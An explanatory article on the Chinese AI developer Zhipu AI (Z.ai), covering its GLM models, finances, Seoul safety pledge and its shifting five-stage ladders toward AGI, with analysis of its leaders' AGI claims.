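# Zhipu AI's stages toward AGI and its Seoul safety pledge

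## What is Zhipu AI?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding assistants. It grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2019, does business abroad as Z.ai, and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Its GLM models rank among the strongest that anyone can download and run. The company says its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and has described several five-stage paths toward it. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises announced at a summit in Seoul. The United States put it on an export blacklist in January 2025.

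### Four terms

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions become good. In a further stage called post-training, developers reward the model for useful behavior, such as following instructions or fixing software.

In the glossary to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, Z.AI Co., Ltd. defines an agent as a model that carries out a chain of steps, using tools and coping with failures, without a person directing each step. Zhipu's AutoGLM, for example, operates phones, browsers and computers through their screens, much as a user would.

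When a developer releases a model with "open weights", anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer can also keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. Zhipu publishes weights and also sells API access. It released GLM-5.2, its flagship of June 2026, under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and sets no geographic limits, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The company calls this open source, though some people reserve that term for releases that also include the training data and code.

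AGI is the hardest of the four to define. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Zhipu's definition, in the *Interim Results Announcement*, is much more demanding: "the sum total of human intelligence", with the eventual ability to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. No single person could meet that standard, so Zhipu's AGI is close to what others call superintelligence. The company is more cautious about the goal when it lists risks for shareholders. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, it warned that AGI was still at an early stage and that it was substantially uncertain whether AGI would be achieved.

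### Origins and names

Zhipu's founders came from the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology, and set up the company on 11 June 2019. One of them, Tang Jie, had created AMiner in 2006, a search service for academic research that Zhipu now owns. The company's backers include the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent and several local government funds, as China Daily (2026) reported.

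The company has had several names. It began as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Limited. On 26 March 2025 it became a joint stock company, as it had to before listing its shares, and took the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. It adopted Z.ai as its international brand the same year, according to Wikipedia's *Z.ai*. In Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026), the board announced that Hong Kong's companies registrar had certified "Z.AI Co., Ltd." as the new legal name on 8 July 2026, and that the shares would trade under the short name "Z.AI" from 17 July. The stock code, 2513, and the company's Chinese name did not change. The Seoul pledge and the American blacklisting both predate the Knowledge Atlas name, so a search under only the newer names can miss them.

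### Who runs it

Tang Jie is a co-founder and a Tsinghua professor. He was chief scientist when the company listed in January 2026, and he wrote to staff that day about the next model. He does not sit on the nine-member board.

When the company published its half-year results on 31 August 2026, Liu Debing chaired that board and was an executive director. Zhang Peng was also an executive director, and Caproasia, a financial news site, named him as chief executive in its 2026 account of the listing. Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor and co-founder, was a non-executive director.

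Tang and Liu jointly control Zhipu with their allies, according to an April 2025 analysis of the company's filings by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Tang directly owned 7.4% of the shares. Liu owned about 0.3% but controlled some 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform. With Li, Zhang and other aligned holders, the group controlled about 37% of the votes. Zhipu has issued new shares twice since then, which will have diluted those stakes somewhat, but most of the people who made promises on its behalf in 2024 still direct it.

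### The GLM models

GLM stands for General Language Model. Zhipu launched the underlying training framework in 2021 and published its first very large model, GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters, in 2022. Later models have two parameter counts, total and active, because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. This keeps a very large model affordable to run.

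| Model | Released | Size, or main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion parameters |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | Current generation at the time of the Seoul pledge |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion parameters, 32 billion active |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Better at coding |
| GLM-4.7 | Late December 2025 | Last release before the flotation |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion active |
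| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | GLM-5 with more post-training |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Handles up to a million tokens at once |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.2's base model with more post-training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Late August 2026 | New, cheaper design: 320 billion parameters, 18 billion active |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | First flagship with a looped design |

The jump to GLM-5 came partly from scale. Zhipu doubled the parameter count and raised the training text from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its model page *GLM-5*. In Zhipu's own comparisons, published in the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then leading American models, on an average of eight benchmarks. Two months later Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which it designed for long tasks. The model could work on a single coding task for up to eight hours,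 planning, running and testing as it went, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026).

GLM-5.2 brought the company wide attention abroad. Shen (2026) wrote in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to place in the global top three on a major benchmark. The headline refers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025.

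Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its API five days later, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (roughly, "GLM-5.3 is stronger, so why didn't it go viral?"). The company kept the architecture and parameter count of GLM-5.2 and spent a month enlarging only post-training, the last stage of training, which makes the model an unusually clear example of what post-training can do. On Zhipu's in-house coding test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more of the tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2. Zhipu acknowledged on its model page *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking skill also improved, and did so faster than the company had expected.

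Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, passes each token through some of its layers of computation several times, where an ordinary language model uses each layer once. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service got the model on 23 November 2026, but Zhipu did not release the weights then. It planned to publish them after it finished "safety hardening", according to a company statement quoted by the developer and blogger Willison in *GLM-5.4* (2026). Zhipu opened the API on 2 December, after a safety assessment, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The company told Yicai that a significantly larger model will follow soon, as reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

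Zhipu released six versions of its flagship model in about 11 months, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. In that time, the model's score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 32 to 60. Zhipu has promised to assess severe risks before it deploys a model, and at this pace it has less than two months to assess each version.

### Money

Zhipu is growing very fast and losing a lot of money. Its revenue rose from RMB 57.4 million in 2022 to RMB 124.5 million in 2023, RMB 312.4 million in 2024 and RMB 724.3 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was RMB 953.9 million, five times as much as in the same period a year earlier. In 2024, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked Zhipu first among China's independent model developers and second overall, with 6.6% of the market.

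In 2025 Zhipu spent RMB 3.18 billion on research and development, over four times its revenue, and lost RMB 4.72 billion. About RMB 0.94 billion of that loss was a non-cash accounting charge on investors' redeemable shares. The company lost another RMB 2.07 billion in the first half of 2026. It had 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025.

Zhipu's main source of revenue has also changed. In the first half of 2025, 85% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own hardware. A year later, 86.5% came from cloud services, where customers pay for use, and coding was the main source. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) attributed the rise in sales to this shift. The shift also matters for safety, because Zhipu can refuse a request or close an account on a service it runs itself, but can't do either for a copy that someone has downloaded.

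Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026 at HK$120, slightly above the offer price of HK$116.20. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, called the listing the world's first by a large-model developer and put the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion. The Reuters reporters Mo and Chen, in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, used the same figure, about US$555 million. The company reported gross proceeds of HK$5.0 billion in its accounts. The 15% difference probably comes from the option that lets underwriters sell extra shares after a listing, which is usually that size.

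In July 2026 Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, more than 13 times the offer price in January. The sale raised about HK$31.4 billion (RMB 27.2 billion), enough to cover more than five years of losses at the 2025 rate. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for anything the company has left undone on safety since then, though it may have been a fair one in 2024, when annual revenue was about a hundredth of the amount raised.

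### Key dates

- May 2024: Zhipu signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- January 2025: the US Commerce Department adds Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of US-controlled technology to the organisations on it.
- February 2025: the deadline for signatories to publish a safety framework, a document on how they will assess severe risks and what they will do about them.
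- 8 January 2026: Zhipu's shares start trading in Hong Kong.
- June 2026: Zhipu releases GLM-5.2.
- 14 August 2026: Zhipu releases GLM-5.3.
- 23 November 2026: Zhipu opens GLM-5.4 to subscribers and holds back the weights.

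## What stages toward AGI has Zhipu described?

Zhipu's leaders have described at least seven sequences of stages toward AGI since 2023. These differ on the order of the stages, the final stage and how far the company has progressed. The three most important, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, each have five stages.

The evidence for these ladders is uneven. Zhipu published the 2026 ladder itself in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The 2024 ladder comes from a talk by Zhang Fan, then Zhipu's chief operating officer. QbitAI (2024), the Chinese technology outlet that hosted the talk, published an edited transcript, which survives as a repost on a telecoms forum. The 2025 ladder comes from press summaries, so its wording is the least certain.

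| | 2024 ladder | 2025 ladder | 2026 ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who described it | Zhang Fan | Zhipu, according to press reports | Zhipu's board |
| When and where | December 2024, QbitAI's MEET 2025 conference | August 2025, press reports | 31 August 2026, half-year results |
| Step 1 | Language | Pre-trained models | Chat |
| Step 2 | Solving complex problems | Alignment and reasoning | Coding |
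| Step 3 | Tool use | Self-learning | Agent |
| Step 4 | Self-learning | Self-awareness | Co-work |
| Step 5 | Surpassing humans | Conscious intelligence | Autonomous AI |
| Zhipu's position | Trying to solve step 4 | AutoGLM is a step toward step 3 | Between steps 2 and 4 |

### Tang Jie's plan from 2019

Tang Jie was thinking in stages well before any of these ladders. In slides from about August 2023, titled *大模型时代的认知智能* (roughly, "Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), he presented a five-year plan that he dated to 2019. Its central idea came from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and conscious, and relies on working memory. Tang wanted to combine a very large pre-trained model, which would hold knowledge, with parts that reason, catch errors and reflect.

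One of his examples of the difference is the question of who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. Quick association turns up two films shot there, "Old School" and "Gone in 60 Seconds", along with their directors. Reaching the answer, Todd Phillips, then requires a slower step of checking which film came out in 2003.

The diagram in the 2023 slides can't be the 2019 original, because Tang had filled its boxes with GLM-130B and ChatGLM, models from 2022 and 2023. But the basic idea does seem to date from 2019. Tang labeled several other pages in the set as coming from a 2019 presentation, and the company, under the name Knowledge Atlas, told shareholders in its annual results for 2025 that "enabling machines to think like humans" had been its sole objective since 2019.

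In the same slides, Tang set out a ten-year plan. AI would learn language in the first year, when Zhipu also meant to catch up with OpenAI. It would learn to use tools by the third year and to collaborate with people by the fifth. By the tenth, it would reach AGI, discover scientific laws and have "primary consciousness". Two years before the 2025 ladder, Tang's plans already had tool use in the middle and consciousness at the end. The first-year goals also included exploring applications in national security and ideology, a goal relevant to the later American blacklisting.

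Tang gave another path in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, his slides for the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference. It started with a text chatbot and moved to one that also handles images, then to an assistant that operates screens, then to a robot. The last box was labeled "AGI?". None of the three later sets of stages includes a robot.

### The 2024 ladder

Zhang Fan's talk was mainly about how businesses could use language models. He mentioned OpenAI's published scale of AGI levels and then offered Zhipu's own.

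Level 1 is language. Zhang thought Zhipu had already done very well at this and that its models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Level 2 is solving complex problems. His example was OpenAI's o1, released that September, which works through a problem at length before answering. Zhang described this as a move from System 1 to System 2, terms Tang had been using for years.

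Level 3 is using tools. A model can do this through an API, by turning a need into a request for outside data, or by reading and tapping the screen of a phone, computer or even a car, as a person would.

Level 4 is self-learning. Zhang argued that people make models smarter by labeling data for them, but once a model is as smart as its labelers, they can't label anything useful for it, so it needs another way to learn. He said Zhipu was trying to solve level 4 with two projects, GLM-zero and GLM-OS, both of which Tang had sketched in his conference slides. GLM-zero was to learn by setting itself exercises, reflecting on its answers and criticizing them. GLM-OS was a design for a general computing system built around a language model, with memory and self-reflection added.

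Zhang's argument works for tasks where a person has to judge the answer, but less well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result. In those fields, a model can improve without human labels long before it reaches human level, so self-learning can come before the fourth step, and on the 2025 ladder it is the third.

At Level 5, AI would surpass humans and investigate ultimate questions such as scientific laws and the origin of the world. Zhang admitted that nobody had a very clear definition of this level yet. The wording probably came from Tang, who used almost the same words about superintelligence in *GLM*, another set of slides from 2024, and headed one of those slides "AGI levels".

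Zhang's first three levels follow OpenAI's closely, but the top two are different in kind. OpenAI's scale, which became public in July 2024, runs from chatbots to reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help invent things) and organizations (AI that can do the work of a whole organization). OpenAI defined its fourth level by what the AI produces, while Zhang defined his by how the AI learns, so an AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, it could help invent a drug without learning anything on its own.

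A few months later, at the BEYOND Expo in 2025, Zhang made less of the difference between Zhipu's stages and OpenAI's. According to TechNode, he presented OpenAI's levels as a roadmap that Zhipu was aligned with, running from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. Collective intelligence resembles OpenAI's "organizations" and has little connection to the origin of the world.

Both scales also lack a level marked as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked in her headline where AGI was on OpenAI's version. Zhang's top level is ASI, which goes beyond AGI in the usual sense of matching people.

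### The 2025 ladder, and where AutoGLM belongs

The five levels of Zhipu's 2025 ladder describe three different kinds of thing. The first two, pre-trained models and then alignment and reasoning, are stages in building a model. Alignment here means training a model to follow instructions and respect human preferences. Zhipu had clearly completed both stages by August 2025, since GLM-4.5, released that July, could reason. The third level, self-learning, is a way for a model to improve. The last two, self-awareness and conscious intelligence, are properties of a mind.

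AutoGLM shows how this affects the numbering. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, announced an upgraded version in November 2024. Liu (2024), in *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent*, reported that it could carry out tasks of more than 50 steps and work across several apps. A month later, Zhang Fan used Zhipu's screen-operating agents as his example of level 3. AutoGLM qualifies because level 3 on his ladder is tool use.

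In August 2025 Zhipu released AutoGLM 2.0, which ran in the cloud so that users could keep using their phones while it worked. Press reports that month described AutoGLM as a step toward level 3. On the new ladder, level 3 is self-learning, so AutoGLM would have to get better through use, not just use tools. An agent that acts in real apps produces a record of what worked and what failed, and engineers could train a model on that record. If AutoGLM produced the record but didn't learn from it, it was at level 3 in 2024 and short of it in 2025 only because the definition of level 3 had changed.

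A model that really taught itself would be at level 4 on Zhipu's 2024 ladder and level 3 on the 2025 one. It would have no particular place on the 2026 ladder, because no level there requires learning. The *Interim Results Announcement* still includes self-training in Zhipu's technical roadmap, separately from the ladder.

In December 2024 Zhipu was trying to solve level 4, and eight months later it was approaching level 3 on a different version of the ladder. A claim that Zhipu is "at level 3" therefore means very little without the year of the ladder being used.

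### The 2026 ladder

Zhipu dropped self-learning and consciousness from its 2026 stages. It defined each stage by what the customer gets, named a technical threshold for every stage after the first, and gave a rough market size for most stages.

| Rung | What the customer gets | Threshold for reaching it | Market estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | A single answer | None | US$100 billion, from web search |
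| Coding | Code that runs | Results that someone can verify | US$500 billion, from software development |
| Agent | A finished chain of steps | Planning over long tasks and recovering from errors | None |
| Co-work | Work that a professional can review | Reliable enough that professionals review it instead of redoing it | US$5 trillion, from knowledge work |
| Autonomous AI | Continuous work toward long-term goals without supervision | The model can judge whether its own output is correct | US$30 trillion in the longer term |

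The last figure is about the size of the US economy. Zhipu links it to new operating systems, new ways of using computers and industry-wide upgrades, which presumably belong to the highest stage. It warned shareholders that the figures were its own rough estimates, not independently verified and not a forecast.

Coding comes second because it suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Code is easy to score because a computer can run it and check whether the tests pass. Zhipu hopes that habits a model learns this way, such as planning and fixing its own mistakes, will carry over to fields where scoring is harder. Its evidence so far is mainly from cybersecurity, the field closest to programming, so the transfer is less impressive than transfer to law or medicine would be.

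Zhipu placed its early 2026 work between the second and fourth stages. It said it had "fully traversed" coding and was validating Co-work in cybersecurity, while its work in fields such as law was still early.

The company also insists that this is a ladder "that can only be climbed sequentially", but its own history doesn't fit that very well. AutoGLM was completing tasks of more than 50 steps in 2024, which sounds like the Agent rung, yet Zhipu didn't declare the Coding rung complete until 2026. The early AutoGLM may well have been too unreliable to count. Liu reported that Zhang Peng conceded at its launch that large models were still some distance from replacing people in office work. But we can't settle the question, because Zhipu has never said how reliable an agent must be to reach the rung.

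Zhipu described two other sequences of stages in 2026. On the March results call, its managers gave investors a five-step scale, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). The steps were AI Coding, where the model completes a programmer's code; Vibe Coding, where a user describes the result without knowing how to program; Agentic Engineering, where the managers placed GLM-5; Long-horizon Tasks, where models would take over work lasting days or weeks; and Autonomous OS, where a language model would become the operating system and decide which services to call on. The last step is close to GLM-OS, which Zhang Fan had put at level 4. When Tang announced the Touch High plan in July, he described a simpler sequence in which AI moves from perception to cognition and then to AGI, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

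### Does the 2026 ladder measure intelligence?

Zhipu describes the stages mostly in terms of what it delivers and how it charges, and says that if a model can't cross a threshold, "the business model for that level does not hold". The same document describes a parallel sequence for sales, in which Zhipu first sold models, then calls to models, then subscriptions, and wants to sell completed tasks.

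The highest stage, Autonomous AI, also falls short of Zhipu's own definition of AGI, the sum of all human intelligence. An AI that guarded a company's network for years without supervision and checked its own work correctly would fit the stage's description even if it knew nothing about physics.

Zhipu's formula for the value of AGI has a similar problem. Knowledge Atlas gave it in the annual results for 2025:

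AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

The upper bound of intelligence is the hardest work a model can do, and token consumption scale is how many tokens customers use. Zhipu said the first determines pricing power and the second determines the size of the commercial value. If intelligence affects the result only through price, the formula is price times quantity, which is ordinary revenue.

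The formula can be applied to Zhipu's own figures for 2026. Between the start of the year and the end of August, the average price of its API roughly doubled and the number of tokens customers used grew more than 40-fold. The product of the two grew about 80-fold, mostly because of volume. Zhipu argues that smarter models increased use because customers could hand over tasks that they couldn't before. This is plausible, given how quickly coding took off. But a company can also raise token consumption with a cheap subscription, or with a model that uses more words to do the same job. Because the formula has no unit for intelligence, it can't distinguish these cases.

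Measuring products still has some merit, because a company can assign itself any level it likes, while a customer who pays for finished work has some evidence that the work is good. If professionals in many fields paid for Co-work and kept paying, that would be better evidence of progress than any of the levels Zhang Fan described in 2024. But it would still be evidence about particular jobs, and AGI is supposed to be general.

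### Tests for passing a step

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) had already proposed rating a system's performance separately from its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. Performance runs from level 0, which is no AI, through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms every human.

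It's hard to use a single scale to compare the progress toward AGI of a chess program, which is superhuman but narrow, and the large multimodal models of 2023, which were general but weak. The team rated those multimodal models "emerging AGI", as DeepLearning.AI noted in *AGI Defined*. Zhipu's own models are also hard to place on a single scale because, by its account, they are strong in programming, promising in cybersecurity and only starting out in law.

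Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, because people can choose to give a capable system very little freedom. By that standard, the upper half of the 2026 ladder is largely a scale of autonomy, since at each rung the model gets a longer task and less supervision.

Zhang Fan mentioned the Turing test for level 1 of Zhipu's 2024 ladder, but he cited no trial in which a GLM model had taken it, and he gave no test for the other levels. The press summaries of the 2025 ladder include no tests either. Its first two levels hardly need one, since a company either has trained such models or hasn't. It is hard to imagine a test for the upper two.

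The 2026 ladder is an improvement here because its thresholds are at least measurable. For the step from Agent to Co-work, one could give accountants or lawyers 200 pieces of the model's work and count how many they would review and correct, and how many they would throw away and redo. For the step to Autonomous AI, one could ask the model to mark its own answers and compare its marks with those of experts. Zhipu hasn't published a pass mark for any of these thresholds or said how many professions a model must satisfy.

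For cybersecurity, it does report benchmark results, such as 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models deal with vulnerabilities in real software. These scores are evidence of skill, but they don't show whether professionals are willing to rely on the output, which is the stated threshold for Co-work.

Nobody else had solved this either. OpenAI's levels came without public tests. Morris and colleagues gave percentiles but no set of tasks on which to calculate them, and they discussed at length how hard it would be to build one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, went further. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and long-term memory, so a model gets a score for each ability as well as a total. The choice of abilities is debatable, but an outsider can run the tests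 and calculate a score, which isn't possible with any of Zhipu's ladders.

### Does consciousness belong on the scale?

Two of the five levels on the 2025 ladder concern awareness. If consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, it doesn't belong on a scale of ability. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and presumably feels nothing, while even a mouse, which can't do algebra, probably feels pain. There is also no accepted test for whether a language model has experiences, so nobody could establish that a company had reached the level. Morris and colleagues left consciousness out of their levels because they wanted to score what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

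Tang seems to have had something more modest in mind, at least in his earlier work. His 2023 slides include a 2020 note on global workspace theory, which holds that the mind contains many unconscious processors working in parallel and that a thought becomes conscious when it is available to all of them. In the note, "conscious learning" is simply machine learning with a goal, which means training a model on data to make a decision. Unconscious processing corresponds to long-term memory, which he compared to pre-training.

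Another slide lists nine abilities that a cognitive AI should have, including setting priorities, making decisions, detecting and correcting errors, and reflecting on and monitoring itself. The list closely follows the functions that the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed global workspace theory, attributed to consciousness.

If the words have this sense in the 2025 ladder, its upper levels describe real abilities. Researchers can test several of them, for example by checking whether a model notices its own mistakes or predicts which questions it will get wrong. The last threshold on the 2026 ladder, judging whether one's own output is correct, is the same kind of ability. So "self-awareness" in 2025 and "Autonomous AI" in 2026 may overlap despite their different names.

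Zhipu may have meant more than self-monitoring. Tang's ten-year plan also called for research on machine emotions and took international work on conscious AI as its benchmark, which suggests the stronger sense. "Conscious intelligence" is a poor label in either case because most people who hear it will think of feelings. If the company means only self-monitoring, it could use that term instead.

### The case for a loose ladder

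Loosely defined stages can help a research company choose a direction years ahead, and a plan can leave a goal vague if a separate test measures it. For example, Tang's ten-year plan made tool use a goal for the third year, without defining it or specifying a measure. By then his group at Tsinghua had already helped build AgentBench, a separate test of how well models act as agents. Its first version tested 25 models in eight environments, including an operating system, a database and online shopping. According to Liu, Zhang Peng later traced AutoGLM back to AgentBench and counted a year and a half of work between the two.

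Loosely defined stages are also easy to change. The ten-year plan had no separate stage for reasoning, but reasoning became level 2 after OpenAI showed with o1 how much a model could gain by reasoning for longer. With precise targets, however, developers learn to raise the score on a benchmark without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

Engineers can also use the 2026 thresholds to decide what to fix next. According to Zhipu, long-term planning and error recovery separate Agent from Coding. Zhipu spent GLM-5.3's extra month of post-training on long tasks, which is roughly what a developer trying to cross that threshold would do.

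All of these benefits go to people inside the company. An outsider can't check whether Zhipu has reached a given step, compare it with a competitor or object when Zhipu moves a step. A promise to act at a certain level of danger also requires that someone can measure that level. Zhipu's 2026 ladder gives a market size for most steps but no measure of safety for any of them.

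## What have Zhipu's leaders claimed about AGI?

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, and Tang Jie, the co-founder, have made most of Zhipu's public claims about AGI. Zhang treats AGI as a distant goal that nobody has defined properly. Tang was also cautious in January 2026, but by July he was telling staff that Zhipu would fail if it didn't reach the summit.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
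| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | Zhang Peng | By 2030 AI might surpass people in some respects and fall far short in many | Open until 2030 |
| 8 January 2026 | Tang Jie | GLM-5 is coming soon, and continual learning is the hardest problem | GLM-5 came out in February. Tang thought continual learning was easing by July |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie | The gap with American models may not have narrowed | GLM-5.2 came close to the leading models on public benchmarks in June |
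| May 2026 | Tang Jie | Long tasks are the likeliest breakthrough of the year | GLM-5.3 finished over 50% more of Zhipu's in-house coding tasks than GLM-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Tang Jie | Chinese models will match Anthropic's Fable before early 2027 | The deadline has not passed |
| 11 July 2026 | Tang Jie | Zhipu will spend two years on AGI research and not chase short-term income from applications | The plan runs to mid-2028 |

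### Zhang Peng did not predict superintelligence by 2030

On the day Zhipu released GLM-4.6, Zhang said the concept of superintelligence was too vague to put a date on, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. A week earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while "likely still falling far short in many areas".

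A system that surpasses humans only in some respects wouldn't be superintelligent in the usual sense, which requires it to beat people at most intellectual tasks. The confusion seems to come from the reporter, who called such a system superintelligence in the opening sentence and wrote that it might be available by 2030. The headline was much closer to what Zhang meant.

Other outlets repeated the 2030 date but left out some or all of his doubt. The Mainstream's *Zhipu AI CEO Says Superintelligent AI by 2030 May Surpass Humans* kept the qualification that AI would surpass humans only in some areas. AI CERTs' *Artificial Superintelligence Forecast* said that Zhipu's chief executive had predicted a "2030 timeline" and expected a tipping point at which AI outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. This is nearly the opposite of what he said. AI CERTs sells professional certifications, and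 it recommended several of them to readers who wanted to prepare.

Only the second half of Zhang's remark could turn out wrong. Machines had already surpassed people in one respect by 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But if AI is as good as people at nearly everything in 2030, Zhang will have been too pessimistic.

### Two definitions of AGI

Zhang said more about the goal in an interview with Fang Sanwen, the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors. The English transcript, Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, is undated, but the interview probably took place in early 2026. Zhang says an international event drove foreign users onto a Chinese social platform "last year", which sounds like the rush of TikTok users to Xiaohongshu in January 2025.

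He told Fang that AGI has no authoritative definition, and that people can very likely achieve it if they define it sensibly. One option is to define it by behavior, as Alan Turing did with intelligence. On this view, AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. Developers can then find the abilities where a model still falls short of the average person and decide what to build next. But Zhang cautioned that imitating the behavior more and more closely doesn't guarantee success, since nobody fully understands what intelligence is or how it forms.

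Zhang also said that Zhipu had its own definition of AGI, but he didn't give it. Tang's July letter defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, the same definition the company later gave shareholders. A model could meet the definition Zhang described and still fall far short of Tang's. If Zhipu ever announces that it has reached AGI, that will mean little until the company says which definition it used.

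Zhang put current models about midway through self-learning, the third step of the 2025 ladder, and expected the rest to take a long time. Before Zhipu went public, he told a Chinese podcast that AGI was a marathon and that he had never believed it would be easy or quick, as quoted in TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026). When the interviewer asked whether he would rather run a company that achieves AGI or one that just makes a lot of profit, he chose AGI and said he wouldn't have to think about it.

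### The listing-day letter and a frank admission

Tang wrote to staff on 8 January 2026, the day the shares began trading. He promised that GLM-5 would arrive soon, set up a new unit called X-Lab for exploratory research and named continual learning as the hardest problem ahead. (Tsinghua has an entrepreneurship program called x-lab, where Tang has also taught. It is a separate thing.)

Zhipu kept the first promise within about a month, when it released GLM-5 in February. Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from its work after release without losing what it already knew. This is hard because training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Zhang listed this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the unresolved ones in his interview with Fang.

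Six months later Tang was much more optimistic. He wrote in July that memory, continual learning and self-judgment had all once seemed to require a new paradigm, but that developers were now making gradual progress on them. For continual learning, his reason was that developers were releasing new models more often, which "approaches" the same result. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because although a new version every two months keeps a model's knowledge fresh, the developer's engineers produce the improvement and the model learns nothing between releases. If a customer corrects the model on Monday, the correction will be lost by Tuesday unless someone has stored it outside the model. Tang may be right that frequent releases are good enough for business, but in that case Zhipu has worked around the hardest problem without solving it.

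On 10 January, two days after the listing, Tang spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua. The other keynote speakers came from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Chinese developers had just had a very good year with open models, but Tang said the gap with American models might not have narrowed. Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, reported that speakers thought the gap with the best closed American systems was still wide and could grow.

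In slides from 2023, Tang had planned for Zhipu to catch up with OpenAI within a year, so by his own account the company was well behind schedule.

### Catching up with Fable

Tang's tone changed in the first half of 2026. In May he wrote on X that the year's most likely breakthrough was in long tasks, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (roughly, "The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move three great mountains", 2026). He compared today's models to a knowledgeable consultant who answers one question at a time, and future ones to an employee who takes a goal and works on it for hours or weeks.

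In June the American developer Anthropic disabled worldwide access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day later. According to RTHK's *Z.ai to use listing cash on AGI push as US gulf closes* (2026), the model ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard and second on Code Arena's front-end coding ranking, at about a sixth of the cost of closed American models. Zheng Qinkai, a technical lead at Zhipu, called GLM-5.2 comparable to the top closed models.

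That same month, an internet user asked when Chinese models would reach the level of Fable. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. This is one of the few forecasts from Zhipu's leaders with even a rough deadline, though Tang didn't say how he would measure Fable's level.

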